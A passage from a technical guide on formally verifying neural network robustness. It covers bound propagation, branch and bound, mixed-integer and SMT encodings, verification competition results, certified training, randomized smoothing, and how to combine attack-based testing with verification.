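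The choice of unit in step 3 strongly affects the number of pieces. Li, Song and Li's method chooses which unit to split using the gap between each unit's upper line and its true value at the spurious counterexample. In their example, one unit ranges from −2 to 18 and another from −4 to 4. At the spurious counterexample, the first unit receives 8, where the gap is 1, and the second receives 0, where the gap is 2. If both have the same weight, splitting the second unit removes twice as much error, even though its range is narrower.

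In the brightness example, splitting the car unit cuts the range of x in two. In a deep network, the condition "this unit is active" cuts through the perturbation set at an angle, and CROWN's final step can minimise only over the whole box. Back in the brightness example, if the verifier assumes that the car unit is active but does not update the airplane unit's range, the bound is 0.6x + 0.1. Its minimum over the whole box is −0.5, at x = −1, although x cannot be negative in this piece.

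β-CROWN, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Beta-CROWN*, corrects this by subtracting βx, where β is any number from zero upwards. Since x is never negative in this piece, the subtraction can only lower the bound there, so it remains valid. The new bound is (0.6 − β)x + 0.1, and β = 0.6 raises its minimum over the box from −0.5 to 0.1. The verifier tunes β together with α and no longer needs a linear program for each piece. The α,β-CROWN tool combines these methods and processes thousands of pieces at once on a graphics processor. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a later addition to the tool, uses linear constraints to cut away parts of a piece that need no further checking.

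Some pieces contain no inputs. The car unit is inactive only if x is at most 0, and the airplane unit is active only if x is at least 0.2, so no input meets both conditions. A verifier that ignores this contradiction computes a margin of 0.7 − x for the piece, with a minimum of −0.3 over the box. It has no unstable unit left to split, so it cannot finish the proof. Xu and colleagues showed that branch and bound with CROWN's bounds alone is incomplete for this reason, and they used linear programming to detect such contradictions. β-CROWN detects them through its correction terms, which here can raise the lower bound to 0.7 + 0.2β for any β, however large. This would be impossible if the piece contained an input.

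### Mixed-integer programming

An exact encoding describes the bend in the ReLU itself and leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable ReLU a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit receives z, between l and u, and returns y, the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

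The constraints force y = z when a = 1, so the unit is active, and y = 0 when a = 0. All four constraints are linear, and the only difficulty is that a must be a whole number. The solver minimises the margin over x, both units' outputs and both 0-or-1 variables, and finds a minimum of 0.5.

Solvers usually begin by letting *a* take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the same linear relaxation as before and the same bound of 0.1. They then branch by setting *a* to 0 or 1, which amounts to splitting the ReLU.

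A simpler version, the big-M encoding, replaces u and −l with one large constant M:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·a, y ≤ z + M(1 − a).

M doesn't affect the exact answer as long as it is at least as large as both u and −l, but it affects how much the solver has to search. In the example, the starting bound is 0 with M = 1.2 for both units and −49.4 with M = 100. An M that is too small makes the verifier unsound. If an engineer sets M = 0.5 for the airplane unit, the constraints exclude every x above 0.7, and the solver misses any counterexample there.

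The solver can use the same encoding to find how large the perturbation set can be while the output stays stable, which is the open-ended question from the ISO/IEC standard. To do this, it minimises the distance to an input that the model mislabels, instead of minimising the margin within a fixed radius.

### SMT solving

SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver looks for values that satisfy a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, or shows that there are none. Like a VNN-LIB file, the list describes a failure. Write y₁ for the output of the car unit and y₂ for that of the airplane unit. The conditions are

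−1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y₁ = ReLU(x), y₂ = ReLU(x − 0.2), y₁ − y₂ + 0.5 ≤ 0.

A general-purpose solver would treat each ReLU as a choice between two cases and might try every combination. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, delays these choices by letting some conditions be violated temporarily and repairing them one by one. It might start with x = 0, y₁ = 0 and y₂ = 0.5. These values satisfy the failure condition, but y₂ should be 0 because the airplane unit returns 0 when x = 0. Raising x to 0.7 makes y₂ match the airplane unit's output, but the car unit now returns 0.7, so y₁ must rise to 0.7. The failure condition would then require y₂ to be at least 1.2, and it cannot exceed 0.8.

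When repairs stop helping, the solver splits a ReLU:

- If the car unit is inactive, x is at most 0, so the airplane unit is inactive too. The failure condition becomes 0.5 ≤ 0.
- If both units are active, it becomes 0.7 ≤ 0.
- If only the car unit is active, it becomes x + 0.5 ≤ 0, but x cannot be negative.

Every case ends in a contradiction, so the solver returns "unsat" and the property is proved.

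Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Its default procedure now adds up how badly an assignment violates the ReLU conditions and tries to reduce the total to zero (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024, *Marabou 2.0*). Marabou can also save a proof certificate containing the tree of cases and, for each final case, the combination of constraints that produces the contradiction. A separate program then checks the tree. This check is useful because a proof may depend on thousands of cases, whereas one run of the model is enough to confirm a counterexample.

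The families of methods overlap considerably. Marabou computes CROWN bounds at each step of its search and can pass the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) analyses Reluplex as a form of branch and bound.

### Encoding classes, numerical outputs and brightness

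To compare the correct class with the others, the verifier should add a final layer that subtracts each wrong class's score from the correct one's before it computes any bounds. In the brightness example, the "car" score is at least 0.5 and the "airplane" score is at most 0.8. Subtracting these separate bounds gives a lower bound of −0.3 on the difference, while bounding the difference directly by linear relaxation gives 0.1. The annual verification competition combines the wrong classes in one query to check whether any of them can outscore the correct class, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

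A model that outputs a number needs two margins. Suppose an insulin pump's network recommends 4.0 units for the original readings, and the requirement allows the recommendation to change by up to 0.5. The verifier has to prove that 4.5 − f(x′) and f(x′) − 3.5 both stay at or above zero. Both margins are linear in the output, so every method described above can handle them.

The added layer that takes only a brightness parameter as input needs just linear steps and ReLUs. For a shift δ, it computes p + δ for each pixel value p. For a factor b, it computes bp and caps the result at 255. A ReLU can reproduce this cap exactly, because min(bp, 255) = 255 − ReLU(255 − bp).

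This encoding can make a proof much easier. For example, a first-layer unit might give half of a photograph's 3,072 values a weight of +1 and the other half a weight of −1. If each value can change independently by up to 10 levels, the unit's sum can change by up to 30,720. If a brightness shift changes all the values equally, the changes cancel and the sum stays the same. With only one input, the verifier can also split the range of δ into short intervals. Splitting a 3,072-dimensional box this way would create far too many pieces, so verifiers of image models usually split ReLUs instead. When Marabou divides a problem among several processors, it splits the inputs by default only if there are ten or fewer.

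The perturbation step has to suit the verification method. Mixed-integer programming accepts any perturbation set that linear constraints can describe, which excludes rotation because pixel values are not linear functions of the angle. α,β-CROWN is more flexible. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), it can verify any function composed of operations it supports, including trigonometric functions.

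### Proof, counterexample or no conclusion

| Method | Possible results | Complete for ReLU networks? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | Proof or no conclusion | No |
| CROWN and α-CROWN | Proof or no conclusion | No |
| Branch and bound | All three | Yes, if it detects contradictory pieces |
| Mixed-integer programming | All three | Yes |
| SMT solving, as in Marabou | All three | Yes |

All of these methods are sound if their bounds are valid and the software is free of errors. For interval propagation and linear relaxation, the computed bound must never exceed the true minimum. In branch and bound, the pieces must also cover the whole perturbation set. In the exact encodings, the constraints must not exclude anything the network can do, as they did when M was too small. Some tools have modes with weaker guarantees. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a method for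 larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee, so a report should name the mode as well as the tool.

Whether a verifier is complete depends on the network's activation functions. Once it has fixed every ReLU as active or inactive, no approximation error remains. In *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) used Marabou on fault-detection networks for satellites, each with a single hidden layer of ten ReLUs. Ten ReLUs allow at most 1,024 combinations, so Marabou always reached a conclusion. Because a sigmoid curves everywhere, splitting its range reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Marabou may therefore fail to reach a conclusion on a network with sigmoids, even when it has time left.

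If a complete verifier finds either a proof or a counterexample for every test image, robust accuracy is known exactly. Tjeng and colleagues did this for a handwritten-digit classifier, with a radius of one tenth of the pixel scale. They found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the rest robust, so robust accuracy was 95.62%.

A complete verifier can also run out of time before reaching a conclusion. Wang and colleagues tested another digit classifier on 200 images, with a radius of three tenths of the pixel scale. CROWN proved 2 of the images robust, and β-CROWN proved 141. The classifier still labelled 153 correctly after a gradient attack with 200 steps. Robust accuracy was therefore between 70.5% and 76.5%, with 12 images undecided. Using only CROWN and counting every missing proof as a failure would have given a robust accuracy of 1%.

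## What does verification cost, and which models can it handle?

A perturbation test runs the model once for each perturbed input, so an engineer can calculate the total time in advance. At 0.003 seconds per run, the speed given for large image classifiers in the DeepPAC paper, 1,000 perturbations of each of 10,000 images take a little over 8 hours. The time for a verification query depends on how many cases the verifier has to check, which nobody knows until it finishes. With 40 unstable ReLUs, there can be about a trillion cases. Branch and bound usually checks only a tiny fraction of them, but the time still varies enormously from one image to the next.

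In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe 60,000 queries that show this spread. In each query, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to try to prove that an image classifier was robust at one test image. It settled 95% of the queries in time. The other 2,994 ran to the limit without a result, taking 832 hours in total, or about 35 days on a single machine.

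### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools in 2026 used a machine with 32 virtual processors and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, and the other three used 64 processors without a graphics card. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which in 2026 ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour per query. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150.

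Eight teams entered the 2025 neural network verification competition, and one withdrew. It had 16 regular benchmarks, each with votes from at least half of the participants, and 9 extended ones. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 queries on the regular benchmarks, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. NeuralSAT settled 2,437 and PyRAT settled 2,092.

Eleven teams took part in 2026, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July. The number of regular benchmarks had grown to 24, with 3,373 queries, so the totals for the two years are not comparable.

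| Tool (2026) | Proved | Refuted | Wrong or invalid answers | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | 208 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | 265 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | 694 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | 642 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | 1,808 |

SuperSimple is a basic tool that its developer entered as a baseline. It runs a gradient attack, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and never splits the problem. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the extra computation in a leading verifier goes into proofs. Vibecheck, a new tool, took second place. Its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

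The results for individual benchmarks show which networks are hard. The table gives those of α,β-CROWN.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Time per query | Proved | Refuted | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | about 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
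| Residual networks for 100 classes of photograph | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,528 | about 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a model is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its queries, though some of those queries allowed only one pixel to change. The lattice networks have just two inputs, so a verifier can cut the input range into small pieces. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet more than a third of their queries were left unresolved. Transformers multiply values that depend on the input, and the products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU is. No tool proved any of the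 45 queries on the binarised classifiers, which restrict most of their weights to +1 or −1 and replace smooth steps with jumps.

These shares don't estimate how often a verifier would succeed on an ordinary test set, because the proposers picked the queries partly for their difficulty. They removed every residual-network query that CROWN could prove by itself. For the transformers, they also removed the images on which a gradient attack had succeeded.

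Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu networks. When researchers first checked these networks, queries took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries within the limit of 116 seconds per query. On the first 45, PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds per query, not counting its start-up time, while NNV took between 19 and 98 seconds and failed to finish one. The choice of tool can therefore still change the running time more than tenfold.

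### Choosing a verifier

The verifier with the highest competition score may still fail on queries that a lower-ranked one can settle. *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) measured this by running eight verifiers on 79 image classifiers, with 100 images per classifier and a perturbation radius of about 3 levels out of 255. The experiments took about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time.

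König ran three of the verifiers on graphics cards. Of 2,500 queries about ReLU networks for small colour photographs, at least one of the three settled 2,364, but all three settled only 1,048. Only one or two verifiers settled the other 1,316, so whether a user got an answer depended on the choice of verifier. The five verifiers that ran on ordinary processors overlapped even less. Of 2,500 queries about handwritten digits, at least one settled 1,913, and all five settled 42. König concludes that the leading verifiers complement one another and that none is best on every query.

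Those tools date from around 2022. The results were more lopsided in the 2026 competition, where α,β-CROWN had the best score, alone or jointly, on 21 of the 24 regular benchmarks. But developers can adapt their tools to the competition's benchmarks beforehand, so an engineer with an unusual network can't assume that the winner's settings will suit it. König used default settings, as most engineers would.

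α,β-CROWN didn't win three of the benchmarks. On one, it found one fewer counterexample than Vibecheck. On another, whose designers had hidden counterexamples that attacks rarely find, it settled six more queries than Vibecheck but lost points for its one wrong answer. On the third, the transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's result needs confirmation because ACT gave ten wrong or invalid answers on other benchmarks. The transformer benchmark's proposers had also removed the images with known counterexamples, so it would probably not expose a verifier that wrongly declared everything proved.

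An engineer should check which verifiers support the network's layers, then try two or three of them on a small sample of the real queries. The fastest can handle most of the queries, and a second tool that uses a different method can try the ones it leaves unresolved. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample for the same query, running the model on the counterexample usually shows which is right.

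Cost also depends on the hardware. A verifier that uses a graphics card normally occupies the whole card with one query, while a machine with 64 processors can work on 64 queries at once. As König points out, using many processors may be more efficient, and graphics cards usually cost more to rent. The multiprocessor machine is better suited to thousands of easy queries than to a few hard ones.

### What makes a network easier to verify

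Fewer unstable units mean fewer cases. Relusplitter, a tool whose output forms one of the 2026 benchmarks, demonstrates this in reverse. It rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable while the network still computes the same function. To see how this is possible, take a unit whose output z always lies between 1 and 3. It is always active, so a verifier can treat it as linear. But z also equals

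ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

and both of these ReLUs are unstable, since z can be above or below 2. If the verifier encloses each of them between straight lines of slope 0.5, its upper bound on the output rises from z to z + 0.5. The function is the same, but the verifier now has an error to remove by splitting.

On the benchmark that includes these rewritten networks, α,β-CROWN still proved all 96 robust queries, while SuperSimple, which cannot split, proved 28. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on both the network's function and how the network computes it, and developers can influence this during training.

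Gowal and colleagues did so with interval bounds, an approach now called certified training. Their training objective is

κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (highest loss that the interval bounds allow).

The developer usually starts with κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and lowers it gradually. Newer methods also use adversarial attacks. MTL-IBP replaces the ordinary loss with the loss on an adversarial example. SABR computes the bounds over a small box around an adversarial example instead of over the whole perturbation set.

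The six networks in the 60,000 queries were trained with MTL-IBP. The table shows each network's results on 10,000 test images. Radii are in pixel levels out of 255, and the last column is the total of proved and undecided images.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Verified accuracy | Proved or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, radius 2 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
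| 10 classes, radius 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| 10 classes, radius 8 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| 10 classes, radius 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |
| 200 classes, radius 1 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 30.17% |
| 200 classes, radius 1 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 32.36% |

The last column counts every image for which α,β-CROWN found no counterexample, so, like accuracy under attack, it is an upper bound on robust accuracy. It exceeds verified accuracy by 1.3 to 14.3 percentage points.

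A network with a narrow gap can still perform poorly. At radius 8 the verifier settled almost every image, but it proved barely a third of them robust, and the networks classified only 57% of unaltered images correctly. In the PRBench comparison, an ordinarily trained classifier of small colour photographs got 94.85% right. Developers who want proofs at this radius currently give up a great deal of accuracy.

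Making a network wider doesn't reliably make it easier to verify. Extra width adds ReLUs, although it doesn't add layers through which errors in the bounds can grow. The wide network had more than twice as many undecided images as the standard one at radius 2, and 70% more at radius 1. The difference was negligible only at radius 8. At radius 2, we can't tell which network is more robust. The wide network has lower verified accuracy, but its robust accuracy could be as high as 74.61%, which is above the upper limit for the standard one.

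Progress at larger radii has been slow. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned four training methods with the same search procedure and compared the best trade-offs each could reach between ordinary and verified accuracy. The newer methods were clearly ahead at smaller radii, but at radius 8 the original interval method from 2018 was still among the best when ordinary accuracy had priority. Every method did worse when tuned on separate images instead of the test set. Since tuning on the test set is the usual practice, published figures for certified training are probably too high.

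In the same study, reducing the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut the computing time for verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks at radius 2 from 1,311 hours to 208. For SABR, the time fell from 1,585 hours to 227. The shorter limit did not change the comparison between networks. An evaluator can therefore compare models with a short limit and use the longer one only for the model that goes into use.

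### Object detectors, tree ensembles and language models

Verifiers can handle some object detectors, though only small ones so far. One 2026 benchmark uses a cut-down version of the YOLO detector that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. For 66 of 72 queries, α,β-CROWN proved that at least one predicted box still identifies the object, which is a weaker requirement than the box staying in the same place.

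Tree ensembles, which are common for tabular data such as loan applications, need no linear relaxation because they contain only comparisons. Each tree compares input values with thresholds until it reaches a leaf, which holds a score, and the ensemble adds the trees' scores. For a single tree, a verifier can list the leaves that the perturbation set reaches and take the lowest score. With several trees, it must also determine which leaves a single input can reach together. Suppose one tree gives 2 if an input is below 5 and −1 otherwise, and a second gives −1 below 5 and 2 otherwise. The total is always 1, but adding the two lowest scores gives −2, the same kind of error that interval propagation makes.

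Mixed-integer programming avoids the error by using one shared 0-or-1 variable for the comparison with 5. The number of combinations can still grow exponentially with the number of trees. But according to Vidal and Ferry, better algorithms and hardware have together made the best mixed-integer solvers between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s.

For text, one approach is to verify only a small last stage. A 2026 benchmark called safeNLP covers classifiers that recognise, for example, when a user is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generated variants of a sentence with the same meaning, used a language model to turn each variant into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box containing all the lists. Verifiers then try to prove that a small network gives the right label everywhere in that box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 queries, with 418 proofs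 and 662 counterexamples, in at most 20 seconds each.

Those proofs don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. The numbers for a new rewording could fall outside the box, where nothing has been proved. A counterexample inside the box may also be a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

Verifying the language model itself is much harder. Verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains when it describes applying the zonotope-based verifier CORA to language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends a related method to GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, to check whether its predicted next word stays the same. The size of the vocabulary is one obstacle, because the model scores 50,257 possible tokens (words or parts of words) and computing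 how all these scores respond to every input value is not feasible.

The GPT-2 results are not strict proofs. The researchers multiply their estimated error by a safety factor and search for false claims using random samples and gradient attacks. They found some false claims with a factor of 1.5 and none with a factor of 2 in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. However, the factor of 2 lowered the reported share of verified samples from 54% to 40% at a radius of 0.002. This radius limits changes to the numbers that represent the words, and a range that small might not include any other word, so robustness to synonyms or typing errors would need a separate requirement.

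### Randomized smoothing for large models

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for models that are too large for a verifier. It treats the model as a black box and builds a new classifier around it. To classify an image, the new classifier adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every value, runs the original model on many noisy copies and returns the most frequent label. If the top label has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is more than one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label for every image within a Euclidean distance of

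radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above its mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and pixel values from 0 to 1, the radius is 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst arrangement of the model's labels. Suppose the top label covers everything on one side of a flat boundary and another label covers everything beyond it. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the near side, the boundary is 2.33 standard deviations away. Moving the image towards the boundary lowers the top label's share, which falls to one half when the image reaches it. Under any other arrangement with the same starting share, the image can move at least as far before the share falls to one half, so the guarantee holds for every model.

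An ordinary noise test gives no such guarantee because it concerns a different classifier and a different claim. The linear classifier with 10,000 inputs shows that the two are compatible. An attacker could change that classifier's label by moving every input by just over 0.1ε, a Euclidean distance of just over 10ε. Smoothing leaves the labels of a linear classifier unchanged, and the largest radius it can certify there is 10ε, slightly less than the distance the attack needs.

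In practice p has to be estimated by sampling. The evaluator first uses a small batch of noisy copies to pick the top label, then a fresh batch to calculate a lower confidence bound on that label's probability. If all 300 copies in a fresh batch get that label, the bound is 99% with 95% confidence, by the same 3/n rule as for a noise test. At 0.003 seconds per run, this takes about a second. The running time depends only on the model's speed and the number of runs, and it doesn't grow exponentially.

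However, larger radii soon require far more runs. With σ = 0.25, using 333 times as many copies, or 100,000, raises the bound on p to 99.997% if they all agree, but the radius only grows from 0.58 to 1.00. More noise also increases the radius, but only if the model can still recognise the image. A σ of 0.25 is already about 64 levels out of 255, which ordinary models handle badly, so developers usually train the model on noisy images first.

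The Euclidean radius of 0.58 also covers less than it seems to. It equals about 148 levels on the 255-level scale. Brightening a 32-by-32 colour photograph by one level moves it a Euclidean distance of about 55, so the certificate covers a uniform shift of up to 2.7 levels. For a 224-by-224 photograph, a one-level shift is a distance of 388, which exceeds the certified radius. Smoothing can handle much larger models than a verifier can, but for large images it certifies only tiny changes if every pixel may change at once.

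The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a company that certifies the smoothed version but runs the original model once per image has no guarantee for the model it uses. The smoothed version runs the original many times per decision, which may be too slow for a car or an aircraft. Each decision also relies on a random sample, so the system can occasionally return a different label from the one the evaluator certified, or has to decline to answer when the vote is close.

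Each certificate also has a small chance of being false. At 95% confidence, up to 50 of 1,000 could be wrong on average. Using 688 copies instead of 300 keeps the 99% bound and reduces that average to at most one. An evaluator should still report these results separately from verified accuracy, since a sound verifier's proof has no such error rate.

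## How are the two phases combined, and in what order?

Most combinations start with testing, because refuting a requirement usually takes much less computation than proving it. Once an adversarial attack finds a counterexample for an input, no sound verifier can prove that input robust, so in the second phase the evaluator can run the verifier only on the remaining inputs.

Suppose a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, and attacks within the required radius succeed on 150 of those. The evaluator sends the remaining 800 to a complete verifier, with a limit of 300 seconds per image.

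| Result | Images | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier is wrong without any perturbation | 50 | No |
| An attack finds a counterexample | 150 | No |
| The verifier finds a counterexample | 60 | No |
| The verifier finds a proof | 620 | Yes |
| The verifier runs out of time | 120 | Unknown |

Robust accuracy is therefore between 62% and 74%. Testing alone showed only that it was at most 80%. Verification takes a long time, since the 120 timeouts alone take 10 hours if the verifier handles one image at a time.

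The evaluator has reason to do more work on those 120 images only if the required robust accuracy is between 62% and 74%, where the result is still undecided. If the requirement is 60%, the model has already passed. If it is 75%, the model has failed. The model also fails at 85%, but the attacks had already shown this, so the second phase was unnecessary for that requirement.

The missing results for the 120 unsettled images can't be reliably estimated from the others, because the images a verifier can't settle are not a random sample. Their smallest margins tend to be close to zero and could be on either side of it. The verifier proved 91% of the 680 settled images robust, and applying the same rate to the 120 would give a robust accuracy of about 73%, but the true rate for those images could be quite different.

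The evaluator should still send a few of the 150 refuted images to the verifier as a check. If the verifier reports a proof for an image with a known counterexample, either the verifier is unsound or the two phases are checking different requirements, for instance because someone forgot to rescale the pixel values. Checking twenty images takes at most 100 minutes.

### Which intensities, perturbations and classes to verify

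Attacks at several intensities show where proofs are worth attempting. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes a verifier for perturbations that change only a few pixels but can change them by any amount. The verifier skips an image if a known counterexample changes no more pixels than the requirement allows. For one network with 512 neurons, 90 of 100 correctly classified images remained candidates when three pixels could change, and the verifier proved all 90 robust. When six pixels could change, 46 remained and it proved 29, while the reported time rose from 0.3 to 53.7 seconds. If even more pixels could change, fewer images would be left to prove and each would probably take longer.

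If the requirement specifies six pixels, such tests help decide whether to start verification at six or train the model further first.

Tests also show which perturbations need attention. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested six classifiers of speed-limit signs under haze, increased contrast and blur. One handled haze relatively well but increased contrast poorly. A model that clearly fails under a perturbation in testing needs repair, so verification time is better spent on perturbations that the model appears to tolerate and that would be dangerous if it didn't.

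A proof of robustness to the wrong perturbation can be misleading. Paterson and colleagues verified two of the classifiers against both haze and small independent changes to every pixel. For one photograph, the second classifier withstood pixel changes about three times as large as the first did (0.006 against 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1), but the first withstood more haze, failing at a density of 62% compared with 53% for the second. An engineer who chose between them by their tolerance to pixel changes would have picked the one that was worse in haze for that photograph.

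Test results for each class can show which proofs would be uninformative. In the haze tests, one class of speed sign seemed almost unaffected. Complete haze turns any photograph into a single colour, and the two most accurate classifiers assigned that uniform image to this class. Correct answers in dense haze therefore partly reflected this default label, and a proof for these photographs wouldn't show that a classifier could still recognise the sign.

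Bosman, Münz and colleagues found that robustness on handwritten digits differed significantly between classes in most of the cases they examined. An evaluator who can run only a limited number of proofs should therefore choose images class by class. In the Renault weld data, a random sample of 1,000 photographs would contain only about 22 defective welds, the class in which mistakes are most serious.

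### Using the verifier's results in further tests

The verifier's 60 counterexamples in the example also show how often the attack misses. At least 210 of the correctly classified images have a counterexample, and the attack found one for 150 of these images, so it missed at least 29%. The evaluator can strengthen the attack with more steps and starting points, check that it now succeeds on the 60 images it missed, and run it on the 120 unresolved images. If it succeeds on 30 of them, robust accuracy is at most 71%. The verifier can then retry the other 90 with a limit of one hour each. If it proves 50 of them robust, robust accuracy is at least 67%, but the 40 still unresolved will have taken another 40 hours.

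Stored counterexamples are also quick tests for later versions of the model. At 0.003 seconds per run, all 210 take less than a second. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, suggest generating further examples from them and retraining the network on the result. But retraining changes the weights, so the 620 proofs no longer apply and both phases have to be repeated. The counterexamples used in training are also no longer a fair test, since the new model may have learned those particular images, so the evaluator should keep some of them out of training.

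### Finding the largest safe radius for one input

An evaluator can look for the largest radius at which an input is robust, which Bosman, Berger and colleagues call the critical ε in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, instead of checking one fixed radius. Each perturbation set contains all the smaller ones, so a proof of robustness at one radius also covers every smaller radius and gives a lower bound on the critical ε. A counterexample rules out robustness at every larger radius too, and so gives an upper bound. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) uses the same kind of monotonicity to reduce the verification work for brightness, contrast and noise.

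Binary search uses this to halve the uncertain range at each step. Take the two-pixel classifier and the image (100, 150), with whole-number pixels and radii from 0 to 32:

1. At radius 16, the verifier finds a proof, so the answer is at least 16.
2. At radius 24, an attack finds the counterexample (80, 170). Its pixels have moved by only 20 levels, so the answer is below 20, not just below 24.
3. At radius 18, an attack finds another counterexample, (82, 168).
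4. At radius 17, an attack finds (83, 167), so the largest safe radius is 16.

Only the first step needed a verifier. In a real network, the attacks will usually stop succeeding somewhat above the true value, and the verifier has to check the range in between.

Bosman and colleagues measured the processor time needed for 12 classifiers of handwritten digits. They searched among 200 radii, with a limit of one hour per query. An ordinary binary search took about 13 queries and 2.8 hours of processor time per image on average. It would need at most 8 queries if every query finished, but when one runs out of time, the search has to try other radii.

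They also ran several queries at once, a method called k-binary search. With two queries, the search tests radii at one third and two thirds of the remaining range. A counterexample at the smaller radius lets the search cancel the query at the larger one, and a proof at the larger radius lets it cancel the query at the smaller one. Two parallel queries cut the average waiting time from 2.7 to 1.9 hours, and eight cut it to 1.2 hours but used 2.7 times as much processor time as the ordinary search. Timeouts or other errors left an unusually wide gap between the bounds for 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image. For some networks that classify photographs or traffic signs, complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results.

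Running an attack first can shorten the verifier's search. If the attack finds a counterexample at a radius of 0.05, only 25 of the 200 candidate radii remain, and the verifier needs at most five queries instead of eight if no query times out.

#### When testing brackets the wrong failure

DeepCert can run the same binary search with tests or with the verifier Marabou. For a haze level e between 0 and 1, it computes each pixel as

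new value = (1 − e) × old value + e × haze colour.

The search starts with the range from 0 to 1 and halves it until it is narrower than 0.002, which takes nine steps. Each step of the testing version runs the model on one image with haze at exactly level e, while each step of the formal version covers every level from 0 to e. The haze formula is linear in e, so Marabou can handle it directly.

Paterson and colleagues compared the two versions on 30 photographs of traffic signs and got the same results for all of them. They then repeated the comparison on 30 photographs of objects, and the results were far apart for one, a truck.

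| Haze level | Label |
|---|---|
| up to 5% | truck |
| 7.23% | automobile |
| 10% and 15% | automobile |
| 18% and 20% | truck |
| 36.5% | bird |

The testing version reported a limit of 36.5%, about five times the level at which the verifier found a failure. Binary search assumes that a model that is right at one level is also right at every lower level. The search tested 50%, where the label was wrong, and then 25%, where it was right, so it continued only above 25% and missed the failures between 7% and 15%.

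Testers can reduce this risk by trying levels at regular intervals. Twenty runs, one at every 5%, would have found the wrong label at 10%. They could still miss a narrower band of failures between two tested levels, but the verifier would find it.

In these comparisons, though, Marabou checked only the simplest networks. Their accuracy was 82% and 85% on traffic signs and below 50% on objects. The convolutional networks, which reached 98% to 99% on the signs, were tested but not formally verified. The close agreement between testing and verification therefore comes from models that an engineer would be unlikely to use.

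#### From single images to a whole model

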